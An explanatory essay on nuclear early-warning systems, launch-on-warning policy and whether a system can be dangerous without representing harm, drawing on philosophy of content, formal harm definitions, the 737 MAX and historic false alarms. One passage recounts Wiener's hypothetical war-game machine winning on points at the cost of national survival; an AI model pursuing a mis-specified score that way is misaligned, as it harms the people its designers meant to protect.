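# Dangerous systems that do not represent the harm they cause: the case of missile warning tied to nuclear retaliation

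## How does a missile-warning system work, and what would tie it to retaliation?

An early-warning system is the satellites, radars, computers and staff that a state uses to detect missile launches and report an attack. A minimal machine that both detected launches and retaliated would need only a sensor that measures infrared light over an enemy's missile fields, a threshold, and a wire to the state's own missiles. When the reading passed the threshold, the machine would launch the missiles. It could kill millions of people without containing anything that represents a city, a death or a war, because it only compares one brightness number with another. It would also launch if something other than a rocket had produced the light.

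Real warning systems are much larger than this, and the publicly known ones report to people, who then decide whether to retaliate. The wired detector is a limiting case, what remains of a real system without those people. How much it differs from a real system depends on what happens to a signal between the satellite and the launch order.

### From the satellite to the President

The American warning system is part of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, which carries warnings to the President and launch orders to the forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make informed and executable nuclear decisions. Some estimates put it at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional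 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These requirements are in tension. Wiring a detector directly to the missile silos, for example, would help ensure that the forces could always launch, but it would also let missiles launch without a presidential order.

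The earliest evidence of an attack is the heat from missile engines. A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight, called the boost phase, and the exhaust plume is bright in the infrared. The satellites that now watch for these plumes, the Space-Based Infrared System, began entering service in 2011 to replace a series from the 1970s. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), a computer scientist's survey of the Cold War systems, reports that satellites can detect a burning engine seconds after launch. But the raw readings mean little until a computer has processed them, which extends the delay to minutes.

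*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the processing in unusual detail. It examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. A newer instruction may have replaced it. The 2011 instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event such as a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using information such as heading and location to work out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer link or by voice.

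According to the instruction, the sensor system or its operator may release a false report if noise looks enough like a missile. Staff can adjust the rate of false reports but can never reduce it to zero. The American military uses two settings. Short-range missiles give troops in a war zone very little time to react, so commanders there accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes objects to its frequent use of that word because real information usually arrives degraded, and he thinks a design that counts on anything better is misleading "if not delusional". The threshold in the toy detector involves the same tradeoff, since lowering it would make the detector catch more missiles but also mistake sunlight for missiles more often.

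Next, radar stations in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, California and Massachusetts track the missile in mid-course, the long unpowered arc after its engines have burned out. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and Borning reports that the radars can detect it within 15. An effective counterstrike needs a launch sequence of at least five minutes, according to an article in War on the Rocks. That leaves about ten minutes for officers to judge the evidence, reach the President and get an answer. This is consistent with a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, which estimates that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

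Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time, leaving about 15 minutes between detecting the heat of the first launch and firing the last missile in response. The Soviet Union faced even less time in the 1980s. American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe would have reached their targets within 12 minutes of launch, although experts disputed whether they could reach the command centres around Moscow.

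Satellites report a launch ten minutes before radar does, but the system waits for the radar because of a rule called dual phenomenology. The rule officially requires confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles", and infrared and radar are the standard pair. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume in infrared but returns no radar echo, while a satellite or piece of debris can return an echo but has no burning engine. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will seldom be wrong at the same time. Waiting for the second sensor takes up roughly half the missile's flight time. The rule also protects only areas that both kinds of sensor cover, and under the 2011 instruction a type of sensor gets the top rating, green, once it covers 75 percent of the threat area.

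In the 1980s, a series of formal conferences stood between the sensor data and the President. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, was fairly routine. The next was the Threat Assessment Conference, which in the false alarm of June 1980 joined the senior duty officers of three command posts: the Pentagon's, that of the bomber and missile forces, and that of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. The highest, the Missile Attack Conference, would bring in the President and all other senior leaders, but nobody had ever called one when Borning wrote. The conferences worked as a filter, because each gave somebody a chance to say that the signal made no sense. Hayes cites figures from a 1985 naval thesis showing that routine display conferences had more than doubled since the late 1970s and conferences to evaluate a possible threat had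 quadrupled, while only six events had gone on to a threat assessment.

Most of this system is unchanged. Flight times are the same, and infrared sensors still detect a launch before radar does. The radars are still in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, and dual phenomenology is still the official procedure. The conferences have been renamed, and appear in the 2011 instruction as National Event and National Threat conferences. The crews' workload has changed far more. On a quiet shift, crews at the satellite control base in Colorado may see between six and 20 missiles, and in recent wars the combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. There are no public figures on how many of these events the staff now examine and dismiss. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic weapons, which fly fast and are harder to track, to leave even less time for a decision.

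### How long a state waits, and who decides

None of this machinery obliges a state to shoot when the warning comes. Borning proposes to arrange policies for retaliation along a spectrum, according to how long a country waits once it believes that an attack is imminent or under way. A state that rides out an attack waits longest: it absorbs the strike and retaliates only after it has verified that one took place. Under launch on impact, it fires after reports of at least one nuclear explosion. Under launch on warning, it fires in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. (Writers use a further term, launch under attack, sometimes as a synonym for launch on warning and sometimes for a policy that demands stronger confirmation.)

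How long a country waits before retaliating is a separate question from whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Under launch on warning, a president may still look at the evidence and refuse. Under automatic retaliation, launch follows when a machine classifies its data as an attack, with no human decision at that moment. People made their decisions earlier, when they chose the threshold and switched the machine on. Automatic retaliation belongs at the far end of the scale because it removes the slowest component, the person. It need not act on early warning, however. Soviet engineers designed the Perimeter system to respond to nuclear explosions, not to missiles in flight.

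Keeping missiles in fixed silos creates pressure to retaliate quickly. According to the National Security Archive (2019), American planners marked Soviet and Chinese missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets, which they meant to destroy quickly. Better guidance made such plans more credible. The old American Titan II was accurate to about 1,300 metres, and the Minuteman III to about 280. A state that expects to lose its silos has a reason to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Submarines at sea do not have this problem, so the Soviet Union, which kept more of its weapons on land than the United States did, had more cause to worry.

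Accounts differ on where the United States sits on the scale. War on the Rocks dates a launch-under-attack posture to 1979, which required Minuteman missiles to launch within 30 minutes of reliable warning. Officials called launch on warning an option, useful because an enemy could never be sure that the United States would not take it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Congress in the 1980s that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the declared doctrine. The Congressional Research Service records that the President has both prompt and delayed options. These accounts are compatible, because a president may be free to wait even when the procedures, the training and the short time available all favour a prompt launch. A plaintiff in a 1980s lawsuit went further, arguing that the time was too short for any presidential decision, so the power to launch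 had in effect passed to subordinates.

One American proposal came fairly close to tying warning directly to retaliation. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested that, if the submarines ever became vulnerable, a detected attack should set off about 50 Minuteman missiles by a procedure fixed entirely in advance. The national leadership would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Garwin would also have relied on several infrared satellites without waiting for radar. Borning points out that this gives up dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Extra satellites of the same kind guard against the failure of one satellite, but not against something that all of them would register as a rocket.

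China may have developed a related weakness in a different way. It now has both large radars and infrared satellites, and the Pentagon says it can launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike lands. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably has no dual phenomenology rule. Their evidence is indirect: Chinese military writers value fast reaction, and Chinese engineers are working on ways to fuse data from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion can reduce noise, but it can also make it hard to tell which sensor detected what, and an officer who acts on a fused score is again relying on a single number and a threshold. Richter and Tom acknowledge that no outsider can determine with high confidence whether China has such a rule, and they think it unlikely that China maintains automated retaliation.

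The publicly known warning systems have no automatic link to retaliation. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this policy to 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must decide before the machine's finding leads to action. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are policy statements, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds the nuclear states to them.

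A person in the chain is also a safeguard only to the extent that they can check the warning. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* says that staff have so little time that they can only believe what the machine delivers. That seems too strong as a general claim, since in June 1980 officers did look at their screens and disbelieve them. But it comes closer to being true when there is less time or no second sensor, because the officer who must approve the launch is then less able to check the warning and more likely to just pass it on.

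### Inputs, consequences and preferences

The wired detector is dangerous, but it does represent its inputs. A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something in the world and that the system uses to choose its outputs. The detector's stored reading meets this description because it stands for the light over the missile fields and determines whether current flows. Real warning systems have far richer representations. The American messages that warn troops of short-range missiles give an estimated time to impact and an estimated impact point or area at risk. A warning computer can therefore hold a state that stands for the city an incoming missile is about to hit.

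The computer can track an incoming warhead without representing the harm that its own signal could cause. To represent that harm, it would need a model of consequences, which is a representation of what the system's own outputs will bring about. The model would have to represent that current in the wire launches missiles, that those missiles destroy another city, and that the other side may then fire back. Even if engineers added enough sensors for the computer to follow every object above the Earth, it would still have no state that stood for the result of its own signal.

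A system that predicts consequences has a preference about them only if it also ranks the predicted outcomes as better or worse and uses that ranking to choose what it does. A program that war planners use to estimate the deaths from a strike has no such preference, because it reports ten thousand or ten million in the same way and does nothing differently in either case. If the planners extended it to select the aim points with the highest predicted death toll, it would have a preference, and a terrible one. The wired detector cannot have such a preference because it doesn't predict outcomes, but it can launch without predicting them.

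## Can a system be dangerous without representing the harm it does?

The wired detector is simple enough to write out as a program. The version below reads an infrared image of the enemy's missile fields and counts the bright points. If it finds enough of them, it closes a relay (an electrically operated switch), which sends current to the silos.

```
count = 0
for point in image:
    if point > 900:
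        count = count + 1
if count >= 5:
    relay = "closed"
```

The image is a grid of numbers, each standing for the infrared light falling on one spot of the sensor. The variable `point` holds these numbers one at a time, and `count` stands for how many spots are very bright. The 900 and the 5 are fixed numbers that a designer chose, presumably after working out how bright a rocket plume looks from orbit and how many missiles an attacker would fire at once. The variable `relay` is a command to the switch, not a reading from it, so it will still hold "closed" if the switch has rusted open.

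Nothing in the program represents the missiles it launches, the city they will hit or the people who live there. Renaming `count` to `missiles` and `relay` to `destroy_city` would not change this, because the program would run exactly as before. The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized such names in 1976 as "wishful mnemonics", because they make a program seem to understand something that only the programmer understands.

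Still, `count` does seem to have something to do with missiles, since the designers built the program to count them. Philosophers have argued for decades over what fixes the meaning of a simple internal state like this one, mostly using thermostats, frogs and bacteria as examples.

### Missile or flash?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. His thermostat can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy declined to ascribe anything more to it, writing that it has "no opinion even about whether the heat is on or off".

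McCarthy's rule was that if a small set of beliefs accounts for everything a machine does, and a larger set accounts for nothing more, we should ascribe the small set. For the toy detector, either "there are five bright points" or "an attack is under way" would be enough. Adding the belief "closing the relay will kill people" would explain nothing more about the program's behaviour, so the rule excludes it. But the rule doesn't settle which of the first two beliefs to ascribe.

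Frogs pose the same problem. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres, which the researchers were tempted to call "bug perceivers", fired when a small dark object entered their field of view and moved about in it. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. A frog will leap at any small object that moves in the right way, even dangled meat, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that keeps still.

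If the signal means "fly", a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog has only been unlucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the main attempts to use functions to determine what such a signal means. On most of these theories, what a state means depends on what natural selection or some similar process selected it to do.

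Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He illustrated a difficulty with his proposal using a kind of ocean bacterium that dies in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacterium pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters also means downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. Somebody with a bar magnet can lead it upwards to its death. In that case, the magnets misrepresent the world if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske found nothing in the biology that favoured one description over the other.

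As with the bacterium, whether the toy detector makes an error depends on what we take it to represent. Suppose sunlight glinting off clouds produces five bright points. The value of `count` is wrong if it means "missiles" but correct if it means "bright points". On the second interpretation, the program makes no error before it launches a nuclear strike.

A second sensor does not remove the ambiguity. Dretske considered a bacterium that could also find its way by light, and concluded that its inner state might just mean "magnetic north or dim light". Dual phenomenology, the rule that infrared and radar must both confirm an attack, narrows the range of things that can set off the system, but a flash together with an echo is still not the same thing as a missile. Dretske's answer was that an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of cues that its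 state could mean instead. By that standard, there is little reason to say the toy detector represents missiles, because it has one cue and can never learn another.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at the part of the animal that uses the signal. In the past, snapping helped frogs to survive only when there was food in front of them, so on her theory the signal means "frog food". David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. One call makes monkeys run into trees, another makes them look up and a third makes them look down. Each call means whatever circumstance makes the response appropriate: a leopard, an eagle or a snake. If there is any circumstance in which launching missiles is appropriate, it is presumably an attack, so these theories favour reading the detector's state as "attack". On Karen Neander's theory, the frog's signal means "something small, dark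 and moving", because the frog's visual system cannot respond to how nutritious something is and so cannot have been selected for doing so. The missile detector likewise cannot respond to what is underneath a bright point, so her theory favours reading its state as "bright point".

Nobody has settled this question. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no earlier solution is convincing, and offers a new one. Some philosophers would say the question has no deep answer for machines, because machines have only the meanings their makers and users give them. On that view, `count` means "missiles" because the designers meant it to.

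The question about harm can be answered without first settling whether the signal represents bright points or missiles. All of these theories tie the signal's meaning to its cause, or to the condition that makes the response worthwhile, and the deaths come afterwards. Another simple check uses the common view that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. A faulty sensor would make the detector wrong about bright points, and sunlight would make it wrong about missiles. But if every warhead it launched were a dud and nobody died, it is hard to see what error the detector would have made, since it never had a state that was true or false according to how many people died.

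One possible exception comes from Millikan's later argument that very simple signals describe and command at the same time, so that the frog's signal means both "food there" and "snap". On that view, the detector's closed relay might mean both "attack under way" and "destroy the enemy", and the duds would be a failure to carry out a command. The signal's meaning would then include something about harm, but only in the way that a written order is about the people it condemns. The program never uses this meaning when it chooses what to do, and it would close the relay even if the missiles carried no warheads.

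### The argument and its two premises

The argument that a system can be dangerous without representing harm is short:

1. A system is dangerous if its outputs are likely enough, in the setting where it runs, to cause serious harm.
2. An output can cause serious harm whether or not anything in the system represents that harm.
3. So a system can be dangerous without representing the harm it does.

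The first premise is plausible because what a device registers and what it causes can vary independently. Suppose two copies of the toy detector run the same program and receive the same image of five bright points. One is in a museum, where its relay rings a bell, and the other is connected to the silos, so it destroys a city. The second copy is far more dangerous, entirely because of what its relay is connected to. McCarthy similarly wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help somebody repair it.

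A follower of Millikan might reply that the two copies represent different things because different machinery uses their signals. The museum copy's state might mean only "time to ring". That may be right, but then the difference in meaning comes from the difference in wiring, and the wiring is already enough to explain the danger.

People call avalanches and gas leaks dangerous, though neither intends harm. Rejecting the first premise by reserving "dangerous" for things that intend harm would therefore contradict how people use the word.

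The second premise is that causing harm is different from representing it. Recent exact definitions of harm make it possible to check this. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. It adds a variable for the outcome, a utility (a number for how good each outcome is for the person affected) and a default utility as a benchmark. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the benchmark and the action caused that outcome in place of a better one.

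The toy detector needs only four variables. Let *F* be 1 if there are at least five bright points, *R* be 1 if the relay closes, *L* be 1 if the missiles launch, and *O* be the fate of the city. The equations are:

- *R* = *F*
- *L* = *R*
- *O* = destroyed if *L* = 1, and intact otherwise

Suppose the people of the city have a utility of 1 if the city is intact and 0 if it is not, and the benchmark is 1. If sunlight makes *F* equal to 1, the relay closes, the missiles launch, and the people's utility is 0, which is below the benchmark. Their utility would have been 1 if the relay had stayed open, so closing the relay harms them.

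The definition needs a careful account of causation to handle harder cases. Suppose that a second detector closes its own relay if the first has not done so within ten seconds. Sunlight sets off the first detector, so the second stays idle. If the first relay had stayed open, the backup would have destroyed the city anyway. Simply comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened therefore implies that the first detector did no harm, which is absurd. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by using an account of causation that lets them hold other parts of the model fixed. If the backup relay is held fixed as open, which it actually was, whether the city is destroyed again depends on the first relay.

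Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure how much harm an action does. They choose a default action for comparison, which for the detector would be leaving the relay open, and calculate

harm = average of max(0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action)).

The average covers the outcomes that were possible under the default action, given what is known about the case. For the false alarm, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, the whole value of the city. They also compare their definition with the one by Beckers and colleagues. With a single action, a single outcome and no chance, that definition only involves checking whether the person's utility is below a threshold and whether any alternative action would have left them better off.

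These definitions differ in their benchmarks and defaults, but neither includes a term for what goes on inside the thing that acts. If the program were replaced by a rusty spring, a trained dog, or an officer who knew exactly what the missiles would do, the harm would be the same as long as *R* still equalled *F*. It would also be the same if the attack were real, since the people in the enemy's city would still die. The definitions leave open whether retaliation could ever justify that harm.

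Intention is different because it depends on what goes on inside the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model an agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if that outcome is what makes the action worth choosing. A poisoner intends the victim's death because they would have no reason to buy the poison if the victim were certain to die tonight anyway. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a behavioural test in which an observer guarantees the outcome by some other means and sees whether the agent changes what it does.

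The detector can cause the city's destruction without intending it under either version of the definition. The first version requires probabilities and utilities, and the detector has neither. The second depends on behaviour, and nothing that happens to the city changes the detector's output. The relay would still close if an asteroid were certain to destroy the city in an hour, or if somebody had secretly removed the warheads so that the missiles could not hurt anyone.

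### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software similar to the toy detector has already killed people. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the plane flies at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS read this angle, known as the angle of attack, from a single vane on the side of the nose, although the plane had two. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, the software pushed the nose down again.

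On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a vane that read 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, according to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, until the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, its left vane had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15.

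MCAS represented the angle of attack, the flaps and the autopilot, but not the
plane's height, the ground or the passengers. It used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes. Other equipment on the plane measured height and sounded warnings as the ground approached, but MCAS did not use that information.

The software's history has a parallel in missile warning. An early design acted only if an accelerometer registered high forces and the vane registered a high angle, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later wanted the software to work at low speeds, where those forces would not occur, so it dropped the accelerometer condition and raised the limit. A high vane reading could then trigger a larger movement without confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

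The crashes are good evidence for the second premise, but they do not show that the lack of a representation caused them. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and missing information in the manuals. In 2020, the United States House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its secrecy and weak government oversight. Before the Federal Aviation Administration let the plane fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two vanes and stay off if they disagreed. It now pushes the nose down only once each time the angle rises too high, and never so far that the pilots cannot overcome it by pulling back. These changes made MCAS safer, but none of them gave it a state that stands for a crash or for the deaths a crash would cause.

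### Designers, wiring and built-in models

The inquiries into the 737 MAX blamed people and institutions. Someone might similarly argue that the danger of the wired detector comes from whoever connected a light meter to a nuclear arsenal, and that calling the machine dangerous excuses them.

The designers of the detector certainly deserve the blame, but a system can remain dangerous after the people to blame for it are gone. Landmines from the wars of the 1970s and 1980s still kill people in Cambodia, including people born long after the fighting ended, even though many of the soldiers who planted the mines are dead. Similarly, if the detector's designers changed their minds or died, the relay would go on working until somebody disconnected it.

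The objection is right about the wiring. A light meter on its own is harmless, as the museum copy shows, so the danger lies in the whole arrangement of sensor, program, relay and missiles. The program does not represent the harm, but another part of the arrangement represents where it will occur, because the missiles' guidance computers hold the coordinates of their targets. Those coordinates steer the missiles after launch but play no part in deciding whether to launch. The guidance computers also contain nothing that distinguishes coordinates in a city from coordinates in the middle of an ocean.

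A subtler objection is that the detector does have a model of consequences, because its designers built theirs into it. They knew what a rocket plume looks like, what a nuclear strike does and why a state might want to retaliate, and the 900, the 5 and the wire all reflect that knowledge. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives this way of speaking some support. It calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and says that even a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. It also says that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, not every detail.

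If that is all "model" means, both the detector and a landmine have one. But such an implicit model reflects only what the designers believed when they finished the device. In Dretske's example, a doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, the bell works as before but no longer indicates a visitor. Similarly, suppose the enemy signs a disarmament treaty and turns its missile fields into a spaceport. The designers would now expect bright plumes to come from satellite launches, and would see that retaliation had become pointless mass murder. The detector would still launch at the fifth bright point, because its designers used a model of consequences to build it but gave it none that it could use itself.

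The built-in model also has every gap in the designers' own picture of the world. If they never thought of sunlight on clouds, neither the 900 nor the 5 will reflect it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith based a general argument about the limits of program correctness on gaps of this kind.

### Does serious danger need a world model?

The remaining objection is that a crude device can do harm but cannot be a serious threat. On this view, a system must act effectively in many different situations to do great damage in a complicated world, which requires a model of the world. Several mathematical results seem to support this.

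The oldest is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that responds to a system's states to keep an outcome as steady as possible, meaning as low as possible in entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Conant and Ashby proved that among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. The response *R* is then a function of the system's state *S*, written *R* = *h*(*S*). They called this function a model.

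Critics have pointed out that the theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the regulator in the theorem observes the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to store or reconstruct anything. A table that lists a response for each state would count as a model, and so would a regulator that always gave the same response, if that response happened to be the best one. Wentworth then proved a stronger result for regulators that must store information before they know what they will need it for. The toy detector "models" the light from the missile fields in the original sense, since the relay is a function of the light, but that doesn't show whether it models what the relay will cause. The detector is also not a good regulator, because launching missiles in response to a sunlit cloud doesn't keep anything steady.

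*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that anybody who could watch the choices of a sufficiently robust agent could work out from them an approximate causal model of its environment. The agent observes some features of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on both. The proof assumes that the decision does not itself change the environment, and that no single decision is best in all circumstances. The crucial assumption is robustness, which means that when somebody changes how the environment works and tells the agent about the change, the agent still does nearly as well as possible. This must hold for a very large range of changes. The smaller the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance, the more accurate the model. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

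*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must also have low regret on a wide variety of goals, including long sequences of simpler ones. The proof shows how to extract a model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. An experimenter has the agent press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: having the door open at most *k* times, or having it open more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as *k* increases, it switches from the second goal to the first. If it switches at around *k*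 = 30, it is acting as though the door opens about 30 percent of the time. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of presses.

Planning normally uses a model and a goal to work out how to act. Richens and colleagues do the reverse, recovering the model from the goal and the actions. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything.

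These theorems are good evidence that a highly capable, flexible agent will have a predictive model of its environment, but the toy detector is neither capable nor flexible. It gives one response to one kind of input, and it fails catastrophically when sunlight is added to its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that their result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, because the behaviour of such agents need not reveal anything useful about how their environment works. The theorems therefore imply that a system without a world model will perform badly at a wide range of tasks, but not that it will be harmless. A system that performs badly while connected to nuclear weapons can do enormous harm.

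The objection holds for a machine that starts with no weapons and has to obtain them against the resistance of armed, intelligent people. Such a machine would need to predict what those people would do, so it would very likely need a world model. The detector doesn't need one to be dangerous, because a state has already connected it to the missiles, and that connection lets it trigger a launch however incompetent it is.

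Even an agent that meets the conditions of these theorems might have no model of the harm it does. Richens and Everitt recover a model only of the things that affect the agent's own utility. If designers rewarded an agent only for detecting launches quickly and accurately, it might develop an excellent model of rockets, clouds and sunlight. The number of people who died after each report would not affect its utility, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to model those deaths.

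Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines much more capable than the toy detector. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared them with the magic in old stories, which grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. He warned that if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

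Wiener's war machine chooses strategies by how well they score, so its designers can go wrong by giving it the wrong score. The toy detector has no score, but it is just as fast and irrevocable, so his advice applies to it too. Its designers can specify what they want only through the numbers 900 and 5, which they must choose before they know everything that might produce five bright points.

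## What have warning systems mistaken for an attack?

Designers of real warning systems cannot foresee everything either, and they discovered some of their omissions only when a false alarm occurred. The five best-known false alarms happened between 1960 and 1995. Nobody launched a missile in any of them. Their causes differed, and a more complete model of the world would have prevented only some of them.

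### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD that a missile attack had begun. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the station reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert level. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway.

A radar measures how far away an object is by timing the echo of a pulse. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and by then a radar that sends many pulses a second has sent dozens more. If it matches the echo to one of the newer pulses, the moon seems to be a few thousand kilometres away instead of nearly 400,000. This is the usual explanation of the alarm. The radar was working and the echo was real, but, as Borning points out, the people who specified how the system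 should behave hadn't thought about the moon.

Borning's article also repeats a claim that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated that number, since there had never been a real missile attack to compare the signal with. It may just have been the label on the top level of the alarm, which would fit the report that NORAD went to its highest alert level. Either way, it could take account only of explanations the designers had considered. If they had not considered the moon, the system could assign a high certainty to an attack when the moon rose over the horizon.

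Accounts also differ on how long the alarm lasted. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, by the computer scientist Henry Thompson with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, says that the Canadian air marshal in command ordered a check, which took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false. But the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which draws on a formerly secret Pentagon history, says that people quickly understood the warning to be false. Both could be true if the officers doubted the warning early but took longer to rule it out. If the check did take that long, real warheads would have been landing by the time it ended, because a missile from the Soviet Union would already have been well into its half-hour flight when the radar detected it.

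The most famous reason for doubt was that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The story goes that a senior officer at NORAD thought to ask where he was. The Soviet Union was unlikely to start a nuclear war while its leader was in a city it would probably destroy. The radar station had no way to represent Khrushchev or his whereabouts. Thompson mentions no order to bombers or missile crews, so the response seems to have gone no further than the alert at NORAD and the check.

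### A test on the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. In a memo explaining the alarm to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote that the display had shown over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way (passed on by White House adviser William Odom as *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). A later National Security Archive posting gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles, presumably including land-based ones.

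The missiles came from a test scenario. Newspapers reported at the time that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and Borning also attributes the alarm to an operator's mistake with a test tape. The National Security Archive calls the newspaper version a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980, he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

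The scenario's designers had meant it to look like an attack, so the system probably represented missiles correctly. But it had no reliable way to tell where its data had come from. Once the simulation was on the live display, simulated missiles looked the same as detected ones. NORAD had seen the danger of testing on working computers and had asked for a separate machine, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the military built a separate test centre for $16 million.

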